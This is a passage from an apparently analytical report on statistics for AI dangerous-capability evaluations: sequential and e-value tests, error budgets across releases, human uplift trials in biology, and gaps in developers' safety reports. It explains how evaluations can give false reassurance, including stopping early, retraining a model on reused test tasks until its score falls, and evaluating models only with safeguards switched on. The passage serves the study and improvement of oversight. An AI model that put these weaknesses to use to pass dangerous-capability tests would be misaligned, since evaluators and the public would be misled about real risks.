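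Repeating trials until a clean result appears is worse. Suppose the evaluator restarts the count after every success, perhaps because she suspects a fault each time, and stops after 299 failures in a row. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will eventually produce such a streak, after about 1,900 trials on average.

If the null hypothesis is that the model adds no danger, a developer that wants reassurance can stop testing while the difference is still non-significant. Corrections for repeated looks don't prevent this, because they only limit how often the test wrongly rejects the null hypothesis.

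### Planned looks

An evaluator who wants to look early can use a Bonferroni correction to divide the error rate among the looks. With five looks at 1% each, a clean run takes 459 trials instead of 299. Stuart Pocock's method also uses the same level at every look but accounts for the overlap in the data, so three looks can each use 2.21% instead of 1.67%. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* gives 1.07% as a sufficient level for ten looks. Without a correction, ten looks would raise the error rate to nearly 20%.

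The O'Brien-Fleming method reserves most of the error rate for the final test. With three looks, its significance levels are about 0.05%, 1.4% and 4.5%, so the final test is almost as powerful as one without interim looks. Both methods were designed for roughly normal data, so an evaluator with only a handful of successes would need exact calculations instead.

These schedules require the evaluator to fix the number and timing of looks. Alpha spending, which Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983, is more flexible. The evaluator decides in advance how much of the 5% to use by each stage of data collection, then calculates the level for each look from the share of data collected so far. In an example from *Sequential Analysis*, researchers planned a first look at a third of the data, at a level of 2.26%. They looked at 38% instead, which raised the level to 2.53% and lowered the level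 for the next look. The method fails if the evaluator chooses when to look based on the results so far.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets an evaluator decide after every trial whether to stop or continue testing. Wald developed it during the Second World War, and the American authorities kept it secret for a time because it greatly reduced the number of observations needed in quality control.

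For an absence claim, the evaluator specifies the threshold rate, here 1%, and an alternative rate for a harmless model, here 0.1%. After f failures and s successes, she calculates how many times as probable the results are at 0.1% as at 1%:

LR = (0.999/0.99)^f × (0.001/0.01)^s

Each failure multiplies this likelihood ratio by about 1.009, and each success divides it by ten. With a 5% limit on false certification (α) and a 10% limit on failing to clear a model at 0.1% (β), Wald's boundaries are

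clear the model if LR ≥ (1 − β)/α = 18

stop without clearing it if LR ≤ β/(1 − α) ≈ 0.105

and she continues while the ratio lies between them. If the model never succeeds, she clears it after

n ≥ ln 18 / ln(0.999/0.99) ≈ 319.4

or 320 trials. To offset one success takes ln 10 / ln(0.999/0.99), or about 254 failures, so each success adds about 255 trials, counting the success itself. A model with one success is cleared after 575. Early successes can end the test at once. The evaluator stops without clearing the model if it succeeds in the first six trials, or succeeds a second time within the first 262.

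Wald's boundaries are approximate. An exact calculation gives a 5.3% chance of wrongly certifying a model whose true rate is at the threshold, and a 96% chance of certifying one whose true rate is 0.1%. Raising the upper boundary from 18 to 20 guarantees that the chance of wrongly certifying a model is at most 5%, and a clean run then needs 332 trials to certify the model.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi claim a saving of up to 40% for their sequential test, which is based on Wald's. This is plausible, but the saving depends on the comparison. In this example, the sequential test needs about 393 trials on average for a model with a true rate of 0.1%. A fixed test with at least the same power needs 628, so the saving is 37%. Compared with the 473-trial test, which clears the same model 92% of the time, the saving is only 17%.

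Some runs take many more trials than the average. About 6% of the time, a model with a true rate of 0.1% is cleared only after 831 trials or more, which makes it hard to plan around a release date. With independent trials, Wald's test always ends eventually, even if the truth lies between the two hypotheses. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* exaggerates when it warns that the test is bound to continue forever in that case. For example, a model with a true rate of 0.4% would need about 440 trials on average here, and would have roughly an even chance of being cleared.

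The evaluator has to choose the alternative rate before testing because that rate determines how much a success counts. With an alternative of 0.5%, a success would only halve the ratio and add about 139 trials, but a run with no successes would take 574. In Kaur's comparison of 0.1% with 0.05%, one harmful output in 520 prompts multiplies the odds in favor of the higher rate by only 1.54.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

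Newer methods drop the lower boundary and allow the evaluator to stop at any time for any reason. They are easiest to understand as a bet. The evaluator starts with one dollar and bets against the null hypothesis that the model's success rate is at least 1%. Each failure multiplies her money by 0.999/0.99, and each success leaves her with a tenth of it. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the bet is fair:

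0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

If the rate is higher, she loses money on average. She can therefore expect to become rich only if the null hypothesis is false.

An e-value is a non-negative quantity whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, and her money after any set number of trials is one. Ville's inequality covers all the stopping points together. If she starts with one dollar and no bet is favourable under the null hypothesis, then

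P(her money ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α at 5%, the evaluator certifies that the capability is absent once she has 20 dollars. She can check after every trial because the 5% limit on the chance of a false certification holds whenever she stops.

Suppose the model succeeds once, on trial 201. Her money develops as follows.

| Trials | Successes so far | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | $2.47 |
| 200 | 0 | $6.11 |
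| 201 | 1 | $0.61 |
| 300 | 1 | $1.50 |
| 400 | 1 | $3.70 |
| 500 | 1 | $9.15 |
| 587 | 1 | $20.10 |

She certifies absence after 587 trials. Without the success, she would have done so after 332, so being able to stop at any time would have required only 33 more trials than the fixed test.

The evaluator's money is the same likelihood ratio as in Wald's test. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) notes that the two procedures are equivalent if Wald's test has no lower boundary. The evaluator may change her bets as she learns, as long as she sets each bet before its trial and it would not make money on average if the null hypothesis were true. Badly chosen bets make the test slower but don't raise its error rate.

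*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) explains that the product of independent e-values is also an e-value. Outside testers could therefore continue a developer's work. If a developer stopped after 100 clean trials with an e-value of 2.47, a government institute could continue from there and reach 20 after another 232 clean trials. With ordinary p-values, adding trials because the first batch was inconclusive would inflate the error rate. The developer would still have to disclose every trial it ran, because leaving out unfavorable ones could make the evidence look stronger than it is.

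### Uses in AI evaluation

Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI models. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) constructs confidence sequences for a new model's average score on a fixed set of questions. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with 95% probability, all contain the true value, so an evaluator can stop testing once the interval is narrow enough. Hsu and Shekhar used earlier models' answers to choose informative questions, but found that picking questions at random sometimes worked better.

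In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) let an auditor use past results to decide which inputs to test next. The auditor bets that the system performs below a required standard on some sizeable group of inputs. In simulations with science questions, an auditor who knew where the weakness was could detect it with 15 to 25 observations. In a test on clinical notes, an automated auditor without this knowledge learned to focus on the categories where the system was least accurate.

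Passing this kind of audit is harder to interpret, because in the simulations, auditors that followed a fixed sampling plan often passed systems that had a weakness. Zhou and colleagues say that this is mathematically correct, since a pass means only that the auditor's strategy failed to find a weakness, but they warn that readers could take it as proof of robustness. They also prove that no anytime-valid test can do better than chance at certifying a pass before the auditor has used up the agreed number of observations, because she might still find the weakness later. For dangerous capabilities, this suggests that an evaluator who searches adaptively can stop early if she finds a danger but has to finish the search before claiming there is none. Wald's test avoids this restriction by drawing all its trials from one fixed pool of tasks, but its conclusion covers only that pool.

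None of these experiments tested dangerous capabilities, although Bukkapatnam and Karuturi designed their sequential test for that purpose. No developer appears to have reported using a sequential test or an e-value in a dangerous-capability evaluation in 2025 or 2026.

### Error budgets across releases

If a developer tests twelve successive models in a year, each exactly at the threshold, and uses the 5% level for each test, it has a 46% chance of falsely certifying at least one. As with any family of tests, these need a correction only if a decision depends on the whole sequence. For example, a government's decision would depend on the whole sequence if it wanted no dangerous release at all.

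The developer doesn't know how many models it will eventually test, so it cannot divide 5% by their number. Online testing solves this by giving each new test a share of a fixed budget. For example, the i-th release could use a level of

α_i = 0.05 × 6 / (π² i²)

These levels add up to 5% even over an infinite sequence. With a 1% threshold and no successes allowed, the first release needs 348 clean trials, the tenth 806 and the hundredth 1,265. The stricter levels again reduce power, so a harmless model with a true rate of 0.1% passes 71% of the time as the first release but only 45% of the time as the tenth. A developer could allot a new 5% each year, which would limit the risk to 5% a year instead of 5% in total.

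Other online methods replenish the budget. In alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine proposed in 2008, each test that fails to reject its null hypothesis uses up part of the budget, and each rejection adds to it. The method controls a version of the false discovery rate and, like Benjamini-Hochberg, becomes lenient when a developer collects easy certificates. A developer that starts with a budget of about 5% and gains 5% for each certificate could certify ten weak early models and then test the eleventh, the one most likely to be dangerous, at a level of about 35%.

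A shrinking error budget is also unsuitable for tests meant to raise an alarm. Bova and colleagues modelled two ways testing can fail as capabilities grow, by underestimating danger and by detecting too late that a model has crossed a threshold. Both failures would become more likely if a developer used an ever stricter significance level to test whether each new model adds danger.

Checkpoints of a single model can be handled more simply. If the developer will certify and release only the final version, earlier tests don't use up any of the allowed error rate. If it may release whichever checkpoint passes, each checkpoint is another chance of false certification and counts toward that rate.

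### Reusing the same tasks

An error budget works only if each new p-value is valid given everything the developer has already learned, and reusing tasks can make it invalid. Suppose a model solves 10 of 100 hacking tasks. The developer trains it not to solve those ten and runs the same 100 tasks again. The model now solves none, which gives a p-value of 0.9^100, or about 0.00003, for a 10% threshold. If the training affected only those ten tasks and close copies of them, the model would still solve about 10% of new tasks of the same kind.

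Tuning usually raises scores on general-ability benchmarks, so reusing a benchmark makes models look better than they are. Dangerous-capability evaluations can err in either direction. A model will look more dangerous than it is if the tasks leak into its training data, and it may look safer than it is if the developer adjusts its safety training until the score falls.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2015, the reusable holdout. The developer works with an open set of tasks, while a program keeps a second set hidden. After each change to the model, the program compares the average scores on the two sets. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised tolerance, it reports only the open score, so the developer learns almost nothing about the hidden tasks. If they differ by more, it reports the hidden score with random noise added and deducts from a fixed budget. Once the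 budget runs out, the developer needs a new hidden set. In the hacking example, the model would score zero on the open tasks and about 10% on the hidden ones, so the program would report the noisy hidden score, revealing the gap.

The method is less suitable for rare successes. Detecting a difference between rates of 0.1% and 1% requires both the tolerance and the noise to be well below one percentage point, which takes thousands of hidden tasks. The two sets must also come from the same distribution. No developer appears to have used a reusable holdout, or an error budget across releases, for dangerous capabilities in 2025 or 2026.

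Reusing a test may do less harm than the theory allows. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but the models kept almost the same ranking. Recht's team attributed the drop mainly to harder images and found little sign of overfitting to the old test. This is only partly reassuring for safety evaluations, because a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability depends on its score, not its ranking. A developer that trains away particular dangerous answers also adapts to the test far more directly than one that picks the better of two image classifiers. Where experts can produce enough tasks, writing new ones for each release or keeping a sealed set for the final test is a simpler way to avoid the problem.

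## Many outcomes in trials of human uplift

An uplift trial is harder to enlarge than an automated test because it needs people. Researchers recruit volunteers and assign them at random to two groups, so the groups differ in skill and motivation only by chance. The treatment group can use an AI model and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. Both groups attempt the same tasks, and the difference in their results estimates the uplift.

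Researchers may have to supervise each participant for hours or weeks, so they tend to measure as much as they can about the few people they have. A trial might score five tasks for accuracy, completeness and speed, at two points in time, and separately for experts and students, which makes 60 comparisons. If the model made no difference and each comparison was tested at the 5% level, the trial would still produce three false positives on average.

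For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of human uplift trials. The trials they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Suppose 110 people are split equally between a control group and a group with access to a model, and 10% of the control group succeed at a task. The model would have to raise the success rate to about 28% for a one-sided test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting the uplift. With a Bonferroni correction for ten outcomes, it would have to raise the rate to about 37%.

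The interviewees worried more about other problems, such as models that change during a trial and control groups that secretly use AI, so Paskov and colleagues left statistical conclusion validity (whether the numbers support the inference) out of their framework. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes it one of five principles and includes the treatment of multiple outcomes under it.

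### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biology experts, who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each cohort could use GPT-4, so each of the four groups had 25 people. The firm Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from ideation to release. Graders who did not know which participants had used the model scored the answers out of 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded the time taken and asked participants to rate the difficulty.

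Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts without it, and 0.82 points higher on completeness. The gains for students were 0.25 and 0.41 points. Innovation scores were low in all groups, and participants with the model did not work faster or find the work easier.

OpenAI ran a one-sided t-test for each combination of metric, task and cohort, and applied a Bonferroni correction. No difference was significant, and a rank-based test gave the same result. Five metrics, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 comparisons. If the correction covered all of them, a p-value had to be below 0.1% to be significant. With 25 people per group, a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. At the 0.1% level, that chance falls to about 24%.

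According to a footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only that outcome and not corrected for multiple comparisons. The footnote doesn't specify a cohort, but the experts' gain was much larger.

OpenAI summarised the result as "at most a mild uplift", but in its discussion it took the results as a sign that GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats, and acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects. It had kept the trial small partly because every participant would learn something about making such threats. It also noted that common statistical methods aim to limit false positives, whereas a false negative could do much more harm in a test meant to give early warning.

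Experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions, while students used the standard version and spent time trying to get around its safeguards. The larger gain for experts may therefore reflect their expertise, the version they used, or both. All participants worked alone in five-hour sessions, and the model had no browsing or data-analysis tools.

OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10, and tried cutoffs of 7, 9 and 10. Each cutoff adds ten comparisons. More experts reached 7 or 8 with the model, but the difference was not statistically significant. On most tasks, too few people reached 9 or 10 for a useful test.

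### The dispute over the correction

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, argued that OpenAI should not have used the Bonferroni correction, which protects against researchers testing many hypotheses and publicising whichever one succeeds. In his view, OpenAI had one obvious question before the trial began, whether the model makes people more accurate, and could have answered it with a single t-test on total accuracy. He called the result the opposite of p-hacking, because a needless correction had made a real effect look like chance.

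Marcus was right that the correction was a poor fit for the trial's purpose, since the trial was looking for harm and a warning based on the uncorrected result could have led to a larger trial. But accuracy was one of five metrics, and there were two cohorts. If OpenAI had not singled out total accuracy beforehand, choosing it after seeing the results would itself be post-hoc selection. The follow-up Marcus suggested, with more experts and one preregistered test, is a good solution.

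Some of his supporting arguments are weaker. He noted that more experts reached the 8-point cutoff with the model on all five tasks, and compared this to five coins landing the same way, which has a probability of 1 in 32. But the same people did all five tasks, so a group that happened to contain more capable people would tend to lead on every task. With a correlation of 0.5 between the tasks, the model group would lead on all five about one time in six even if GPT-4 had no effect.

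He also pointed to the formulation task, where four of 25 experts reached the cutoff with the model and one of 25 without it. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.17. He was wrong to complain that OpenAI had not named its statistical test, since an appendix describes the t-tests.

Both sides focused on whether the effect was significant, but the claim of "at most a mild uplift" needs an upper bound. If a difference is significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the corresponding 95% upper bound is less than twice the estimate. So if the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88 points, the trial excludes an average gain of more than about 1.8 points out of 10. Biosecurity experts would have to judge whether a gain of 1.8 points would be dangerous, and OpenAI conceded that nobody yet knew how large an increase would matter.

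The result for GPT-4 was soon of little use for judging newer models. Fortune (2025) reported in June that OpenAI expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk level for biological weapons. Later trials used newer models, and the largest trial measured laboratory work instead of written answers.

### A laboratory trial with one primary outcome

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 novices, most of them undergraduates, who worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Seventy-seven could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety classifiers, and 76 had only the internet. The five tasks represented steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless substitutes. Staff assessed the samples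 without knowing which group they came from.

A primary outcome is the result that researchers choose in advance as the basis for their main conclusion. Before participants began, Hong and colleagues registered theirs, which was completing the core sequence of cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. They counted success at each of those three tasks, and at RNA quantification, as secondary outcomes. They registered their detailed statistical plan after the trial had started but before they learned which participants were in which group.

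The table gives their results for all 153 participants. The risk ratio is the success rate with models divided by the rate without them.

| Outcome | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) | Risk ratio (95% interval) | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (primary) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.059 |
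| Molecular cloning | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.290 |

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the core sequence. Hong and colleagues had planned for a rise from 18.8% to 40.4%, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted a rise from 12% to 27%. The interval for the difference excludes increases that large but includes a doubling of the 6.6% baseline. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 (here, a rise to about 12%). They also caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because newer models and better tools may help novices more.

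They did not correct the secondary outcomes for multiple comparisons, reasoning that each reflects a distinct laboratory skill. Four independent tests at the 5% level have about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. That reason is not sufficient, because the number of tests to correct for depends on the decision they inform. A better justification is that this was a search for harm. A correction would not have changed the main results, since none of the four p-values was below 0.05.

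Correcting for multiple comparisons matters more for other analyses in the trial. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded at cell culture with models and 62.5% without them (p = 0.025). A Bonferroni correction for four tasks raises the p-value to 0.10. Leaving out people who stopped attending can also bias the comparison despite random assignment, because the reasons for stopping may differ between the groups. Among all participants, those with models succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average (p = 0.02), but this was one of five planned comparisons of time, and correcting for all five also raises the p-value to 0.10.

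Hong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that access to models improved cell culture performance. That conclusion is too firm, because they compared the two groups about 30 times, counting intermediate milestones, completion times and both sets of participants. Cell culture performance would be a good primary outcome for a new trial.

They also combined the five tasks in a hierarchical Bayesian model, which they chose from four candidates after the trial. It estimated that, for a typical task of this kind, access to models multiplies the success rate by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability of some uplift. For the core sequence, the estimate was 1.32, even though participants with models completed it less often than those without. Part of the difference comes from pooling with the other tasks. Pooling is reasonable if models help similarly across tasks, but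 the trial gives some reason to doubt that. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials.

The group with models was also ahead on partial progress, at 21 of 22 recorded steps. These results are not independent, because the same people went through successive steps and had to pass the earlier ones to reach the later ones. A regression that treated each person's furthest step as one result gave an 81% to 96% probability that models helped, depending on the task.

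### Knowledge tasks at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects with models from the same period. Researchers from SecureBio, the data company Scale AI and elsewhere gave novices tasks from eight benchmarks relevant to biosecurity. Participants spent up to 13 hours on the longest tasks.

Ten people without a science background answered questions for two months, alternating between using models and working without them. Another 47 people with science backgrounds and programming experience were each in one group and usually did one longer coding or design task.

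Access to models raised overall accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, about a 3.5-fold increase. The headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, although Zhang, Knight and colleagues describe participants with models as 4.16 times more accurate. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, the average score was 27.7% with models and 5.1% without. On a test about human pathogens, it was 41.3% with models and 10.4% without. Participants with models did better than those without on seven of the eight benchmarks, and beat experts without AI on three of the four that had expert scores.

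Choosing among eight benchmarks could not plausibly produce an effect this large. If the interval is accurate, the overall result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for a thousand tests. The small number of participants is a more serious limitation. Ten people produced the results on six written benchmarks, and giving them more questions improves the estimate for those ten more than the estimate for novices in general. Comparing each person's results with and without models removes much of the effect of differences in ability, but participants alternated between conditions in a fixed pattern instead of a random one.

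The contrast with the laboratory trial has several likely causes, the most important being the difference in tasks. Models working alone outscored novices with models on most of the benchmarks, so a participant could often do well by copying the model's answer. The laboratory trial required hands-on work with living cells, which participants could not do by copying an answer. Both groups in that trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

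Only one benchmark, a virology design challenge, showed no uplift. Participants with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%. Both groups received the key scientific paper, and Zhang, Knight and colleagues suggest that this made the task a test of understanding information rather than finding it. The comparison is uncertain because the researchers accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions.

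Some of their participants also had experience testing models and writing prompts. The laboratory novices had four hours of general training, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis. More experienced users might have got more from the models.

The choice of measure further exaggerates the contrast. In the laboratory trial, cell culture success rose from 55.3% to 68.8%, which is a risk ratio of 1.25 but an odds ratio of about 1.8. The knowledge trial's 4.16 is an odds ratio, so the comparable figure is 1.8. The knowledge trial still shows far more uplift, but the results are compatible because a model can greatly improve a novice's answers and still leave most of the practical difficulty. A developer that ran both kinds of trial and reported only one could therefore mislead readers in either direction.

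### Choosing the main analysis

Researchers can avoid many multiplicity problems by deciding in advance how to combine their outcomes, but the best choice depends on how they expect a model to help. Suppose a trial has 75 people in each group and scores everyone on five tasks. Scores on any two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, and the model raises scores on the tasks it affects by 0.4 standard deviations. The table shows the approximate chance of detecting the effect with a one-sided test. When the model helps with all five tasks, detecting the effect on any one of them is enough.

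| Analysis | Model helps with all five tasks | Model helps with one task | False alarm if the model never helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One primary task | 79% | 79% if it is the chosen task, 5% if not | 5% |
| Average score on all five tasks | 94% | 16% | 5% |
| Five tests with a Bonferroni correction | 87% | 55% | under 5% |
| Five tests without a correction | 97% | 79% | 17% |

A single primary outcome needs no correction and prevents researchers from choosing the best-looking result later, but it can miss a benefit on a task they didn't expect the model to help with. Averaging the outcomes works well when the benefit is broad. An average would have suited OpenAI's question about accuracy, and it is close to what Marcus recommended. However, it is a poor measure when a model removes only one obstacle, which may be enough to make an attack possible. Testing each outcome separately, with a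 correction for multiple comparisons, is a compromise when researchers don't know which task a model will help with.

The core sequence in the laboratory trial was a different kind of composite, which required participants to succeed at every part. This reflects the real threat well, since someone who completes two of three necessary steps has not made a virus. But it also makes success rare, and the trial's main comparison was based on only nine successes. Recording how far each participant got uses far more of the data. Researchers could make that the primary outcome if they can justify treating partial progress as a sign of danger.

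A stricter significance threshold would require even larger samples. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.5%, which would have raised the required number of participants from 75 to about 130 per group under the planning assumptions of Hong and colleagues.

A developer who wants to claim that a model provides no dangerous uplift should use a non-inferiority test as the main analysis. This test compares an upper bound on the uplift with a danger threshold. For the core sequence, the method behind the published interval gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of about 5.4 percentage points. The laboratory trial would therefore support the claim if the danger threshold were an increase of 10 points. If the threshold were a doubling of the success rate, the trial would not quite support the claim (p ≈ 0.07). With a 6.6% success rate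 in both groups, a new trial would need about 380 people per group for an 80% chance of excluding a doubling.

A claim that uplift is below the threshold on every task holds only if every task passes, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons, and adding irrelevant outcomes does not make it easier to support. But researchers still have to decide before the trial whether to measure uplift in percentage points or as a ratio, because the choice can change which tasks pass. In the laboratory trial, judging by the upper ends of the intervals, every outcome except cell culture would meet a limit of 20 percentage points. If the limit were a doubling of the success rate, cell culture and cloning would pass, while virus production, RNA quantification and the core sequence would fail.

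## What developers report and what they leave out

Outsiders can sometimes prove that a developer left out evaluations or their results. More often they can show only that a report lacks the details that would expose an omission, and sometimes they merely suspect one, based on the developer's incentives.

### Omissions that outsiders can prove

The clearest omissions occur when a developer mentions an evaluation without giving its results. Meta said in 2025 that it had tested its Llama 4 models for help with biological threats and cyberattacks, but published no scores. Amazon said it had done some red-teaming of its Nova models, deliberately trying to provoke harmful behaviour, but gave no results either. The missing results may have been reassuring.

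Developers have also dropped caveats and changed scoring rules. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it said that its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, had become so easy that it could no longer rule out a dangerous capability. In its Claude 4 report, Anthropic said the models were below the LAB-Bench threshold but did not mention the earlier warning. Anthropic had also planned to give models ten attempts at each AI research task but later allowed only one, which lowers the score. Google DeepMind first reported a single-attempt score of about 0.15 on its only evaluation of AI research ability, then recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72.

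None of these cases shows a developer getting an alarming score and hiding it. The best evidence of deliberate selection in AI still comes from Chatbot Arena, where developers privately tested several variants and submitted the highest scorer. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cite research on the Chatbot Arena case and warn only that similar problems might arise in future safety reports. They do criticise the existing practice of publishing results only for models with their safeguards switched on. Such a model may score low because it refuses to answer, and its score could rise sharply once someone finds a way around the refusals.

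McCaslin and colleagues also point out that Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests and that Merck obscured data on the heart risks of its drug Vioxx for five years. These examples justify some suspicion of any company that tests its own product, but they are not evidence about AI developers. OpenAI's system card (2026) classified GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. A developer that hid every alarming result would not have published this. But the classification is weak evidence about less conspicuous choices, such as which biology test to leave out when a model is close to a threshold.

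Outside testers sometimes get very different scores from the developer's. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for its successor, Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6, though Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. The gap suggests that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, but a developer can use a weak set-up because it lacks time as easily as because it wants low scores.

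### Missing counts

Selection is harder to detect when a report gives percentages without the counts behind them. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures about leading models, Kaur found only one harm rate reported with an exact numerator and denominator, though reporting both would take only a few words. None of the nine disclosures described the dependence between trials, which readers need to work out the effective sample size. These findings are provisional because Kaur is publishing the full audit separately, and they cover rates of harmful output, not success at dangerous tasks.

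The only complete rate appears to be in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Kaur calculates a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and did not report how many of them were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, which is a rate of 0.24% to 1.2% per response. The rate per response matters more for a claim about deployment because users receive individual responses.

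*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a much larger survey of AI benchmarks in general, combined public records of about 102,000 results from 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to reproduce the result. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of these settings and the developers' contained none. Some settings may have appeared in the original reports without reaching the database, so these figures probably overstate how much developers leave out.

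The survey's finding about independent checks is more worrying for absence claims. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Results differed by more than the survey's 5% threshold in about half of the groups where several organisations had reported on the same metric. A reader who has only the developer's score therefore cannot assume that someone else would have got a similar one.

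A developer can report an accurate score without saying which of a benchmark's tasks it covers. Reuel and colleagues trace a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" to the advanced-maths part of a smaller version of the benchmark. A biology score labelled only with the benchmark's name could cover the whole test or just the section where the model did worst.

### Strong scores without an explanation

Sometimes a developer publishes high scores and still concludes that a capability is absent. In 2025 OpenAI reported four biological evaluations of its o3 model. o3 did so well on one that OpenAI called it nearly saturated, and it matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not explain why these results placed o3 below that level or what result would have placed it above.

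The other leading developers had similar gaps in their reports. Google DeepMind stated that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key stages of making a weapon. It published scores from six multiple-choice tests without a human comparison and did not specify what results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic treated three simulated networks as a key indicator of cyber risk, but wrote only that Claude Opus 4 generally did better on them than Sonnet 3.7, which had already passed two of the three. OpenAI said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking puzzles, although its Deep Research system solved 70% of them.

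The conclusions may still have been right. A developer could reasonably cite the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues to argue that high scores on biology questions do not show that a model can help someone make a weapon. But then those questions can rule out the ability only when the score is low, and a developer whose model scores high has to show which other evidence supports its claim.

Developers have since changed their approach, though not always as critics wanted. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's 2026 safety policy puts less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. A practical reason for the change is that the model had reached the top of the scale on many of the concrete tests. An overall assessment also lets Anthropic explain how different pieces of evidence fit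 together. But it gives outsiders no single score at which the conclusion would change, and Anthropic can decide how much weight to give each test after seeing the results.

### Claims that rest on another model

Anthropic's system cards from summer 2026 show one way that claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability can become linked. The card *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers Mythos 5, places both models below CB-2, the level for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

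Anthropic later compared other models with Mythos 5 to support its claims about them. It placed Claude Sonnet 5 below its threshold for automated AI research because the model was less capable than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model lacked CB-2 capabilities and posed no more chemical and biological risk than Mythos 5.

A comparison of this kind takes little work and is often convincing. If Sonnet 5 is weaker than Mythos 5 at every relevant task and Mythos 5 is below the threshold, Sonnet 5 must be below it too. But if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos 5 and CB-2, it could be wrong about Opus 5 for the same reason, no matter how many tests the two models take.

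Comparing each model with its immediate predecessor would be worse. Suppose six successive models have true success rates of 10%, 12%, 14%, 16%, 18% and 20% on hacking tasks, and the developer tests each model on 100 tasks. A one-sided test at the 5% level has only about a 10% to 12% chance of detecting each increase. The developer could easily report five times that the new model was not significantly more dangerous, even though the success rate had doubled overall. McCaslin and colleagues call this a "ratcheting" effect and recommend comparisons with human experts where possible.

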